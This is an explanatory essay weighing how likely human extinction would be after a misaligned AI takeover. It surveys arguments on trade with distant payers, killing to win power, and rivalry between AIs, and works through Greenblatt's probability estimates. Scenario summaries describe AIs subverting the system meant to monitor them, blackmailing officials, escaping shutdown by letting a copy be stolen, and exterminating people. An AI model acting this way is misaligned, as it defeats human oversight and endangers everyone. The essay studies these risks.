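A commenter on Greenblatt's notes asked why an AI that acted on small motivations would act on the one we want. It might want to make Earth beautiful, maximise obedience to law, or fill the planet with rewarding work for a personal assistant, and any of these could leave no room for people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do as it liked with the planet and still use few resources to keep people alive somewhere else. That reply covers motives concerning Earth but not motives concerning the people themselves.

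Humans are everywhere in the data used to train AI, so an AI could well end up with preferences about them in particular. It might want people's approval and rewire their brains to get it, or it might be content with an imitation. One commenter compared this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy, and thought that something fake can satisfy many human desires. The reader on the Redwood Research site thought that if an AI took over with some trace of concern for people, that concern would nearly always be crude, and the AI would simulate low-quality humans who praised its work around the clock. The reader therefore gave only about a 1% chance that the AI's own preferences would protect us.

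Greenblatt expects such specific preferences to be rarer than that, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably endorse something less particular than a fixed wish about the state of existing humans. In Habryka's version, the same reflection would remove the AI's kindness. If reflection tends to remove attachments to particular beings, it should weaken both the wish to alter existing people and the wish to protect them. An AI left with neither would let them die as its industry grew.

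An AI's slight concern for humans would do little to protect them if it also had motives to harm them. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motivation could be enough to stop an AI from killing people as a by-product of its industry, because it would give up almost nothing by sparing them. But an AI that wanted to change people, or found it useful to kill them to win power, would give up something it cared about by leaving them alone. He thinks such an AI would leave people alone only if concern for them were one of its main priorities.

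## Whether others might pay an AI to spare humans

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive as part of a trade, if someone else offered it something in return. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%. When a commenter asked how much of this came from trade, he replied: "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic? Idk though." He later put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%. Someone who shared his other views but expected nothing from trade would therefore lower the 85% to about 35% and estimate a much higher chance of extinction.

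Humans on Earth can't be the ones who pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their supplement, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who couldn't punish it for breaking it. This argument doesn't apply to a distant party that has resources of its own and pays only if the AI spares people.

### Four ways an AI might be paid

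The simplest way this could happen is ordinary trade. An AI spreading through space could meet an alien civilisation and learn that the aliens would give it several star systems for the humans from the AI's home planet. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. A reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be so many aliens that some would care even if the average one didn't.

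In acausal trade, two sides that never meet each act on a prediction of what the other will do. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, events that could go either way go both ways, in separate branches of reality. Suppose that in another branch humans built AI that did what they intended. They now own billions of galaxies and want people to survive in branches where misaligned AI took over. They work out which AIs tend to take over elsewhere, including the field's stock example, an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible. They will turn ten of their planets into paperclips if they predict that this AI would leave Earth alone. The AI can't observe them, but it predicts that they have this policy, so it gives up one planet here to get ten there. Aliens in distant parts of the universe could make the same offer.

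In a LessWrong post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi describes a version that uses simulations. Humans who have solved alignment run many convincing simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the humans check whether it changes its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

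An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in one. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so it should spare them if:

10p > 1 − p

That holds if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during the takeover, but would still pay two planets for permanently leaving some population alive and free. Even an AI that had killed most of humanity would then have a reason not to kill the rest.

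Evidential cooperation involves no offers at all. Imagine two strangers in separate rooms, each with £1 that they can either keep or put into a slot that gives the other person £3. If they think so alike that they nearly always choose the same, a person who gives can expect to receive £3, while a person who keeps the money will probably have only £1. Let *m* be the chance that they choose the same. Giving is better if:

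3m > 1 + 3(1 − m)

That requires *m* to be above two thirds. If the slot turned £1 into £1,000, *m* would need to be only slightly above one half. In a large enough universe, an AI might expect many distant agents to reason as it does. By sparing its creators, it would gain evidence that those agents also do small favours for others, including AIs with its own goals. Christiano thinks this reasoning is enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says the argument has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

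Each route prevents extinction only if several things are true at once.

| Route | Who must care, and be able to pay | How the AI must reason | What it must work out before people are dead | What the payers must want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with aliens met later | Aliens within the AI's reach | Ordinary planning | That such buyers may exist | Living people, not just stored scans |
| Acausal trade | Humans or aliens it will never meet | It must treat their predictions of its choice as a reason to choose differently | Roughly what they would offer | People left alive and free |
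| Simulation offers | A civilisation that controls its AI and can afford the rewards | It must take seriously that its world may be simulated | That the simulators probably reward mercy | The same |
| Evidential cooperation | Distant agents that return favours in general | It must treat its own choice as evidence of theirs | That evolved beings generally value survival | Survival, as the humans themselves understand it |

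### Whether anyone could afford it

Before Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that decision theory would not save us. However sophisticated an AI's reasoning, he argued, it trades only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, so somebody has to give it something in return. He also argued that humans could not get half the universe by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi accepts this and asks only for Earth.

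How much the payers need depends on how often they exist. Let *q* be the share of all resources, across every branch and distant region, that belongs to civilisations willing to pay, and assume that misaligned AIs own the rest. Let *g* be the share of their resources that the payers spend on AIs' goals, and *d*, as before, the share that an AI loses by sparing people. The AIs come out ahead if:

q × g > (1 − q) × d

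The table applies this to Ord's figures for a one-month delay (one part in 60 billion) and a one-year delay (one part in five billion), assuming that an AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, wherever they are.

| Share of resources held by possible payers | Share they must spend to cover a month's delay | Share they must spend to cover a year's delay | Where the figure comes from |
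|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion | Greenblatt's guess for all evolved life |
| 1/10 | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 560 million | A commenter's guess for the chance of solving alignment |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 5 million | Greenblatt's more pessimistic case for evolved life |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1/6 | More than they have | A level Greenblatt calls "rough" for trade |
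| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | More than they have | More than they have | Soares's threshold for buying a single star |

The last row comes from Soares's main objection. The probability someone gives to humanity solving alignment can differ from the share of branches in which it does. Someone might think the odds are 50/50 only because they don't know whether the problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, humanity may fail in nearly every branch that resembles ours. Soares calculated that if success required 75 lucky coin flips, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for everyone else with all they had.

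Greenblatt replied that tiny random events determine who is born, so if one event about 35 years ago had gone differently, Soares would never have been born. If Soares's work lowers the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, such an event changes humanity's prospects by about that much, vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that if Soares really thought success so improbable, he would do more good by paying for bed nets against malaria. Soares answered that he works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter, and that other worlds could still be doomed. He agreed that 75 coin flips would very probably have been enough fifty years ago. His best guess was that they would not be enough for a doomed Earth today, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

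Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have less reason to care about us in particular and many more lost civilisations to save. Soares also thought they would waste most of their payments on civilisations that could have existed but never did, though he withdrew this point after a private exchange with Matolcsi. Simulators can look for real species in their own territory that are about to launch a misaligned AI, and an AI that can't tell whether such simulators are watching it should accept their offer.

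Greenblatt is only guessing that evolved life holds half of everything, but the table shows that the payment would still be affordable if the true share were 500 times smaller. The survivors closest to us are therefore not the only possible payers, and Soares's objection is much weaker against a large pool of civilisations that in effect agree to insure one another.

### Whether they would choose to pay

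Soares also doubted that the survivors would want to spend their resources this way. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so rescuing another branch would not be worthwhile even without transaction costs. Others in the discussion asked why a civilisation that wanted more Earths would not build them at home, which should be much easier than paying a hostile AI elsewhere.

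This is a good objection if the payers only want as much happy life as possible. Matolcsi admits that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, since it gives up several planets to save one, but says he would pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He also doesn't need a majority to agree. He thinks a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of its territory, allowing for rival aliens who might claim some of it. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them could match that loss with their combined shares.

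The people who would have to keep today's promises might not do so. One commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter thought that even this fraction would matter to future utilitarians, because they would not run out of good uses for resources as people do now. Another participant pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether the promise would be kept, and might put the chance of payment at 50%. With Matolcsi's ten planets, *p* would then have to exceed 1/6 instead of 1/11.

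Even generous distant survivors might not save anyone on this Earth. Soares suggested that members of an insurance pool could run simulations of the people who had died, which avoids having to work out what the AI wants and pay it. Those people would go on living only in some sense.

### Whether the AI would respond in time

An extremely capable AI could still ignore all these offers. If it followed causal decision theory, it would consider only what its actions cause, and sparing humans on Earth doesn't cause anybody in another branch to do anything. It would therefore turn down acausal trade and evidential cooperation. Theories that recognise such non-causal links do well by their own standard, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this doesn't imply that agents who follow them gain more resources. So competition and training need not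 produce AIs that follow such theories.

Simulation offers are meant partly for AIs like these. An AI that might be in a simulation can expect sparing humans to bring the reward through ordinary cause and effect. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI might still refuse to give up a real planet because of simulators it has never seen, though he guesses that such an AI would be bad at the scheming a takeover requires.

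Soares saw no reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replied that the most obvious people to simulate Earth just before powerful AI are the descendants of those who lived through it. Another commenter noted that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for not sparing humans. Matolcsi thought humans would outbid such an AI, because some would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that valued every planet equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one.

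Greenblatt agreed with most of Matolcsi's conclusion but thought the simulations added little. An AI that reasons well and values resources in proportion to their amount cares about the total payment and how likely the payment is, so accurate predictions of its behaviour would work as well as simulations. If an AI could be swayed by the sheer number of simulations, everyone who ran them would exploit it, and it would soon have nothing left to trade.

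The timing worries him more. An AI gives up most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. If those civilisations know that its early decisions don't depend on theirs, no trade takes place. In 2023 he gave this as one reason he didn't put the chance of extinction lower. By 2025 he thought it "pretty plausible" that AIs would be able to trade acausally before their industry killed everyone. His example was the ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published that year, where he thinks the AIs could probably have traded this way before they killed humanity. However, if killing people helps an AI to win, it may kill them before considering any offers.

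### What the highest bidder would want

Even if others would pay an AI to spare humans and the AI took their offers seriously, they might want different things. A sceptic commenting on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which has to allow for many gods who want different things. Some buyers might pay for humans to live freely around their own star. Others might prefer a pristine stored copy to a population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions, or might only be curious about us. The AI would have to choose before it knew who the buyers were. The sceptic thought it would store or upload everyone, because it could then offer copies to the widest range of buyers and rebuild the Solar System later if anyone asked. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted that the original humans live on without interruption.

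This objection applies especially strongly to trade with aliens the AI meets later. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so the AI would have to wait tens of millions of years for a sale, and might keep only scans of humans in the meantime. Soares came to think that the simulation argument amounts to this kind of sale, since aliens close enough to set up a test could announce themselves and buy the humans. He expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because most buyers would be acting on their own whims, not out of obligation to us.

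Greenblatt suggested it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that humans consider nearly as bad as being killed. He also pointed out that some parties would pay the AI not to do such things. The sceptic agreed that respect for others' boundaries would be unusually common among bidders, but thought aliens might respect our agency the way we respect a tree's rather than a dog's.

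Bids for copies of people and bids for living people may conflict less than the sceptic supposed. If an AI can scan people without killing them, it can sell the copies to collectors and keep the originals alive for anyone who wants that. Buyers who want living people then need to pay only for the extra delay, which Greenblatt thinks is short. Their offer would fail if scanning destroyed the brain, or if someone paid more for humanity to end. Greenblatt also says someone might pay an AI to harm people as part of a threat against those who care about them. He thinks this is unlikely, but that it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

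### The probabilities people give

Greenblatt estimates a roughly 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive, assuming the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for some other outcome. If trade and intrinsic concern, to which he assigns 35%, were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84% (100% − 25% × 65%), close to his original 85%. If there were only a two-thirds chance that both of his conditions for trade held, the chance from trade would fall to 50% and the total to about 68%.

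The two routes aren't independent either. Greenblatt accepts that if humans, after reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both kind AIs and kind payers. Anyone who doubts that kindness is common should therefore lower both estimates. His argument doesn't require most civilisations to be kind, though, because he thinks a tiny fraction of them could pay enough.

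Matolcsi gives no overall probability that trade would save humans, but he thinks the possibility is a strong argument against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. Soares gave no figure even after his concession. He suggested that people should expect "oblivion" after an intelligence explosion, with any exceptions coming mostly from sales to nearby aliens. The Redwood reader put the chance of AI having any motive to spare us at 10 to 15% at most, so their estimate for trade can't be higher. The sceptic who raised the bidding problem put the chance that trade would save people from something like death below 50%, and said it would be below 1% if they didn't doubt their own way of modelling the question.

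## Deaths from the takeover itself and from rivalry between AIs

The arguments about slight concern and trade mostly apply to AIs that have already won. People could also die earlier, while AIs are still trying to seize power, or later, if the AIs that seized it fight one another. In either case, killing people or refusing to slow down to spare them could improve an AI's chance of controlling the future.

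### When killing improves the odds

Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of keeping power if it leaves people alone and a 99% chance if it kills most of them. Sparing them would reduce the resources it can expect to control by about 1%. That loss is about 600 million times the loss from a month's delay, which is one part in 60 billion.

Let *w* be the AI's chance of keeping power if it spares people, *k* its chance if it kills most of them, and *f* the share of its resources that it would give up for their sake. It spares them if:

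f > (k − w) / k

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| The AI's position | Chance of keeping power if it spares people | Chance if it kills most of them | Share of expected resources given up by sparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely strong enough to win | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Clearly ahead | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| Overwhelmingly ahead | Practically 100% | Higher by under one in a billion | Under a billionth |

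An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would spare them only in the last case. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt classes an AI's concern for people as large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for them. But an AI willing to give up exactly a thousandth would not spare people in the first two cases either.

Christiano thinks very powerful AIs would be in the third position. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. He worries more about weak AIs, which might make threats and carry them out, or might be unable to make humans harmless without killing them. Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people. An AI that had seized a lot of power without total dominance might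 kill most of humanity simply because people still posed a slight threat to it.

Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He says it could kill most people or almost nobody.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that by far the most plausible route to extinction was an AI killing people in order to take over. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that every later step would be simpler with nobody left to interfere. The commenter could imagine people surviving only if a single AI became powerful so quickly that they posed no danger to it, and noted that Greenblatt considers such a sudden leap unlikely.

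Greenblatt replied that mass killing also provokes people to fight back. He asked how much an AI would gain from additional deaths, since killing 90% of people might not improve its odds much over killing 30%. An AI that kills only to win has no reason to continue to extinction once further deaths stop helping.

An AI would also endanger itself by killing the people who keep it running. The commenter assumed that it would strike once there were enough robots to replace them. The most dangerous period would therefore begin when the AI no longer needed human workers and end when human resistance no longer threatened it. If the AI became militarily dominant before it had enough robots, there would be no such period.

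AIs might also try to seize power and fail before another succeeds. Greenblatt thinks failed attempts could kill many people, and he includes those deaths in his estimate. He also argues that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, in reply to a commenter who thought only the strength of the leading AI mattered. For example, if ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of benefiting from mass death, the chance that at least one would benefit is about 40%.

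Failed takeover attempts probably add more to expected deaths than to the chance of extinction, because someone usually survives to defeat the AI. Preventing these attempts would save lives even if it didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

### Coups and conquests

Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by an argument that human coups typically kill a much smaller fraction of a country's people than one might fear from an AI takeover. He thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the best plan for whoever stages a coup, and that the same is true for AI. He gave no death tolls.

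Several commenters objected that coup leaders avoid mass killing because they want a population to rule, while an AI would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt replied that a regime living off mineral wealth needs very few of its citizens. Another reader answered that such a regime still has to sell its minerals, and that other countries have imposed sanctions on governments for killing even a few thousand people. An AI that intended to take over the whole world would not need to keep its trading partners.

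These objections are strong for the end of a takeover but weaker for the beginning. An AI that still depends on human technicians, suppliers and officials has much the same reasons for restraint as a coup leader. Greenblatt mentions one of them, that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. But he also concedes that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way it doesn't help a human plotter. The coup analogy therefore gives some reason to expect restraint while the AI needs people, and almost none afterwards.

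Conquest may be a closer comparison, because conquerors don't always want the people who live on the land. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, gives the example of the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the country of 9 million surrendered. Counting only those deaths, the Germans gained control by killing about 0.01% of the population.

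The count leaves out everyone who died elsewhere in the invasion, but including them would not change the conclusion that control can require few deaths. During the occupation that followed, the Germans deported and murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, whom the Dutch state could no longer protect. So a takeover that kills few people can still be followed by many deaths.

Some forecasters start from how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for superhuman AI. One is the arrival of a newly dominant species. The share of other species that died out as a result ranges from zero to 67%, depending on which animals he counts, with a weighted average of about 7%. Other classes include dangerous inventions, and governments and companies, which are more capable than any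 individual.

Together, his classes imply a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. They also imply that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. Depending on the method, the averages are 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for control.

Dividing one average by the other would not give the probability of extinction after a takeover, because the second is a share of resources, not a probability. Freitas-Groff also calls the exercise rough and non-academic, but it shows that dominance has been much more common than extermination. However, humans drove many species extinct by hunting them or taking their habitat, without needing to defeat them first, so those extinctions are better evidence about indifference than about killing to win.

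### Taking power slowly

An AI that people trust may not need violence to take over. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American AI could attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but this would be risky because people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it works through ordinary politics by giving excellent advice, trading favours and mostly following the rules. It does something like blackmailing an official only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

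By mid-2028 it has subverted the system meant to monitor it, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It manages the human workers who build its factories, which by the end of the year produce a million robots a month. In 2029 it and its Chinese rival arrange for a single successor to replace them, which people believe will serve both countries. The successor waits unusually long before betraying anyone, since its chance of success rises as it gathers more power. Diseases disappear, poverty ends, and most people conclude that the AI has the aims its makers intended.

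In early 2030 the AI's industry begins to spread into areas where people live. The AI builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains for possible study or revival.

Greenblatt uses this story to answer the commenter who expected mass killing to help an AI win. He argues that killing people at the end makes almost no difference to the AI's prospects, and that doing so at any earlier point would only have added risk and provoked a stronger response. This is a good answer, because in the story humans probably lost their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, two and a half years before they died.

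The story is not very reassuring about extinction, though. The AI kills people because they are in the way of its factories, so it does not care about them enough to keep building around them. A slow takeover removes the strategic reason for killing people, and their survival then depends on whether the AI has some concern for them or expects someone to reward it for sparing them.

A slow takeover also requires people not to notice, or not to act, for years. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario that changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, describes what might happen if people do notice and act. Researchers at the leading company find evidence that its AI is misaligned, and the American government orders the company to shut it down. Before the shutdown, the AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy later escapes onto computers around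 the world. The copy then considers whether to kill or disempower all humans or make a deal with them.

One reader of the scenario said the resulting treaty gave the escaped AI at most a quarter of the resources of space and its Chinese ally at most half, and left human institutions to distribute the rest. An AI too weak to win safely might therefore bargain instead of killing. If it kept the bargain, Greenblatt would not count the result as a takeover. Fewer of the AIs that took over would then be weak but cautious, and a larger share would have chosen force.

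### Rivalry between AIs

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A delay of a few days would matter almost nothing to AIs as a group, because the galaxies would still be available afterward. But an AI that moves a few days faster than another might win a much larger share of them. Each AI might therefore refuse to slow down for humans, or take resources that humans need, even if all of them would prefer people to survive.

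Suppose that two AIs have equal industry and that one stops building for a month to move people into shelters. If industry doubles once a year, the AI that stopped will have about 6% less than its rival. With a doubling time of one month, it will have half as much, and with two weeks, less than a quarter. If falling this far behind would make it lose a war, it might lose everything by pausing. *AI 2027* assumes a doubling time of about a year for an early robot economy and considers it possible that this will eventually fall to a few weeks.

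The same problem could arise if only some AIs wanted to expand quickly. Greenblatt points out that the others would have to persuade or fight them to prevent the expansion. Rivalry could also make AIs act sooner. A commenter on his notes suggested that if several misaligned AIs were close to being able to take over, each would have a reason to try a risky plan before another did. Earlier attempts would come from weaker AIs, which are the most likely to need mass killing to succeed.

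Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. On that view, rivalry is less dangerous, although Soares has other reasons to expect people to die.

Rival AIs might also reach an agreement. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different aims, but neither wants to fight, so they design a common successor that pursues a compromise between them. Each side watches the other replace its old AIs with the new one. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already enforce the agreement. Either side could still hide data centres, but the new AIs can help search for them. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the two AIs agree to something like a company merger, with copies of both working throughout the same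 organisation so that neither can easily cheat.

Nobody has built anything like this, and both scenarios assume that it works. But AIs would have a very strong incentive to find a way to avoid a war that could destroy much of what they were fighting over. If they could agree to share the universe, they could also agree to all pause for a month, and each would lose very little by it. They would include that term only if at least one of them wanted people to survive, and the same ability to cooperate would make it easier for them to defeat humanity.

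Rivalry seems more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. During a war, protecting people may put an AI at too great a disadvantage. But once it has won, sparing the survivors would take few of its resources, so a victor with even slight concern for humans would protect them. Extinction would require a race that lasted until Earth was unlivable, or a victor with no such concern. The same reasoning applies to an AI that kills to defeat humans, and it may help explain why Greenblatt's estimate for the struggle for power includes many deaths but only a 5% chance of extinction.

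### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin gives four reasons to think a takeover would probably kill either less than 1% of people or more than 99%.

Levin first argues that people would fight back. Greenblatt describes industry killing people as a by-product, but Levin thinks that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die without resisting, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to avoid killing them during the takeover, but too little to avoid killing them afterwards.

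This argument works well against an AI that starts to ruin the planet before it is secure, but not against a slow takeover. In *AI 2027*, the AI disempowers people over years, and nobody can resist by the time the factories spread. The required level of concern is also less peculiar than Levin suggests, because an AI might, like the one in the story, avoid killing during the takeover out of caution rather than concern.

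Levin's second reason is that complex systems tend to limit damage until they suddenly fail. Hospitals and drug factories prevent many deaths in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if hospitals overflow and factories shut. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres can follow if it loses. Levin likewise expects human defences to either detect and beat a hostile superintelligence early or collapse, leaving nothing to stop it from killing everyone.

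The third is that only a narrow range of conditions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about 35% or 50%. Levin thinks this is because only a small range of speeds and angles produces an impact that about half the passengers survive. Likewise, a superintelligence would seldom have exactly the abilities and intentions needed to kill half of us. Within a few decades of destroying Hiroshima with a nuclear weapon, people could destroy tens of thousands of cities, and an AI might similarly acquire far more killing power than it needed.

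Eight billion people live in very different places, whereas the passengers on an airliner all go through the same crash. Wars and plagues have often killed part of a population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. Neither involved an enemy able to kill everyone, so they don't refute Levin, but they show that intermediate death tolls are not extremely unusual.

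Levin's last reason is that AIs may be irrational. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and he expects some future cases to be similar. Such an AI might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, without weighing how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people. This mainly makes extinction more likely, and doesn't explain why intermediate outcomes should be rare. An AI prone to psychotic episodes might also be bad at a takeover that required years of careful deception, so its attempt could be more likely to fail.

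A participant in the forum discussion where MacAskill gave his estimate reached a similar view without Levin's analogies. After thinking through how a takeover would work, the participant found a death rate of around 35% implausible and considered under 5% or over 95% more plausible, even for very violent takeovers.

Greenblatt expects takeovers that don't cause extinction to kill about 35% of people on average. That average would be the same if 35% of those takeovers killed almost everyone and the rest killed nobody. But he gives some weight to outcomes in between, since he puts the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people without causing extinction at about 10%, and expects other takeovers to kill smaller fractions.

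In a separate LessWrong exchange, one participant found a death toll of about a billion suspiciously specific, and could more easily imagine an accident that killed millions or a takeover that killed almost everyone. Another replied that there might be a huge war fought with weapons of mass destruction, that AIs might slaughter people in some countries to slightly improve their chance of keeping control, or that competing groups of AIs might cause extreme environmental damage even if they preferred to keep humans alive. This participant's very uncertain guess was that such events would kill around a billion people, though the number could be much higher or lower. If the same fraction of people died as in the Second World War, the toll would be about 300 million.

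These examples make a convincing case that intermediate death tolls are possible. Levin's account seems strongest if humanity and a single AI fight to the finish, and weakest if several AIs compete or if the AI stops killing once it is secure. The disagreement affects the number of deaths more than the chance of extinction, because 400 million people would still be alive if 95% died.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

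A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought nuclear weapons made deaths during a takeover much more likely than Greenblatt believed. An AI might provoke a nuclear war if enough robots, power supplies and factories would survive for it to rebuild. Someone well informed had told the commenter that nobody knew whether any humans would survive a nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight.

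Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill under 25% of people. He thought the explosions would probably kill fewer than a billion directly, and he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter consulted a chatbot, which roughly agreed with Greenblatt, and then conceded that their own information, from a conversation in 2017, was probably out of date. The commenter added that someone with AI-developed technology could prevent many famine deaths if they chose to. Neither had calculated a death toll, so their agreement is weak evidence for Greenblatt's estimate.

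Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined literal extinction more systematically in 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote that his team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone by nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

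They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They judged that an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but that this would be difficult to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, some communities would isolate themselves, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and an AI that secretly released enough of them could leave nowhere habitable.

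Vermeer's team concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems needed to cause it, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that Vermeer had tested the wrong sequence of events. It argued that an AI could first take control without killing many people, as in the Netherlands, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A reader replied that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods capable of causing extinction. The response was that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others, and has no reason to hurry.

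RAND's four requirements are a useful check on the probability that anyone will try to exterminate humanity and succeed, but they matter much less for the probability of extinction given takeover. An AI with effectively all power already controls the physical systems and no longer needs to hide. It probably also has enough robots to manage without people, or soon will. The only remaining requirement is that the AI aims to cause extinction.

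Extinction may not even require an AI to aim for it. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but they all involve an AI using particular weapons or gases against a world that humans still run. They don't include extinction as a by-product of industry. The last few thousand people would be hard to find and kill, which is a good reason to expect survivors from the fight for power itself, but not from an industrial expansion afterwards.

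## How the estimates are calculated and why they differ

Greenblatt is the only person who has published enough of his working for a reader to redo his estimate. In his notes for Redwood Research, he gives separate probabilities to three causes of extinction: the AIs' industrial expansion, their desire to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and the struggle for power. His numbers assume that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it lets it continue faithfully.

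### Greenblatt's calculation

Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from industrial expansion. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, either of their own or because others would pay them. He then puts the chance that a slight motivation would not be enough at around 20%, since the AIs might be impatient, might be racing one another or might never get round to acting on it. The chance that they have the motivation and that it is enough is then:

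85% × 80% = 68%

Greenblatt calls this 70%. He then allows for AIs that care a good deal more. He sees perhaps a 30% chance that they would give up over a thousandth of their resources for people, which would probably outweigh impatience and the other obstacles. If it always did, the 20% would fall to about 14%. He lowers it to 15%:

85% × 85% = 72%

He also adds a little because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry causes mass death, meaning the death of a high fraction of people. He thinks extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points.

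Greenblatt doesn't explain the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motivation to spare anyone (100% − 85%). That fits his view that AIs with effectively all power and no such motivation would kill everyone. The other 10 points would then come from AIs that wanted to spare people, but not strongly enough, and left only some alive. The match may be a coincidence, but it affects the result of the calculation with other people's numbers.

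He gives a 4% chance that the AIs cause extinction because they actively want people dead or changed, and a 5% chance that the struggle for power does, provided industry has not. If the three causes are independent, humanity escapes all of them with a probability of 85% × 96% × 95% = 77.5%, so:

P(extinction given takeover) = 100% − 77.5% = 22.5%

Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. Simply adding the three figures gives 24%.

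Overlap between the causes makes little difference to this total. The 5% applies only to the 85% of takeovers in which industry doesn't cause extinction, so it adds about 4 percentage points to the 15%. The total is 19% if every AI that wanted people dead would have caused extinction in some other way anyway, and 23% if none would have.

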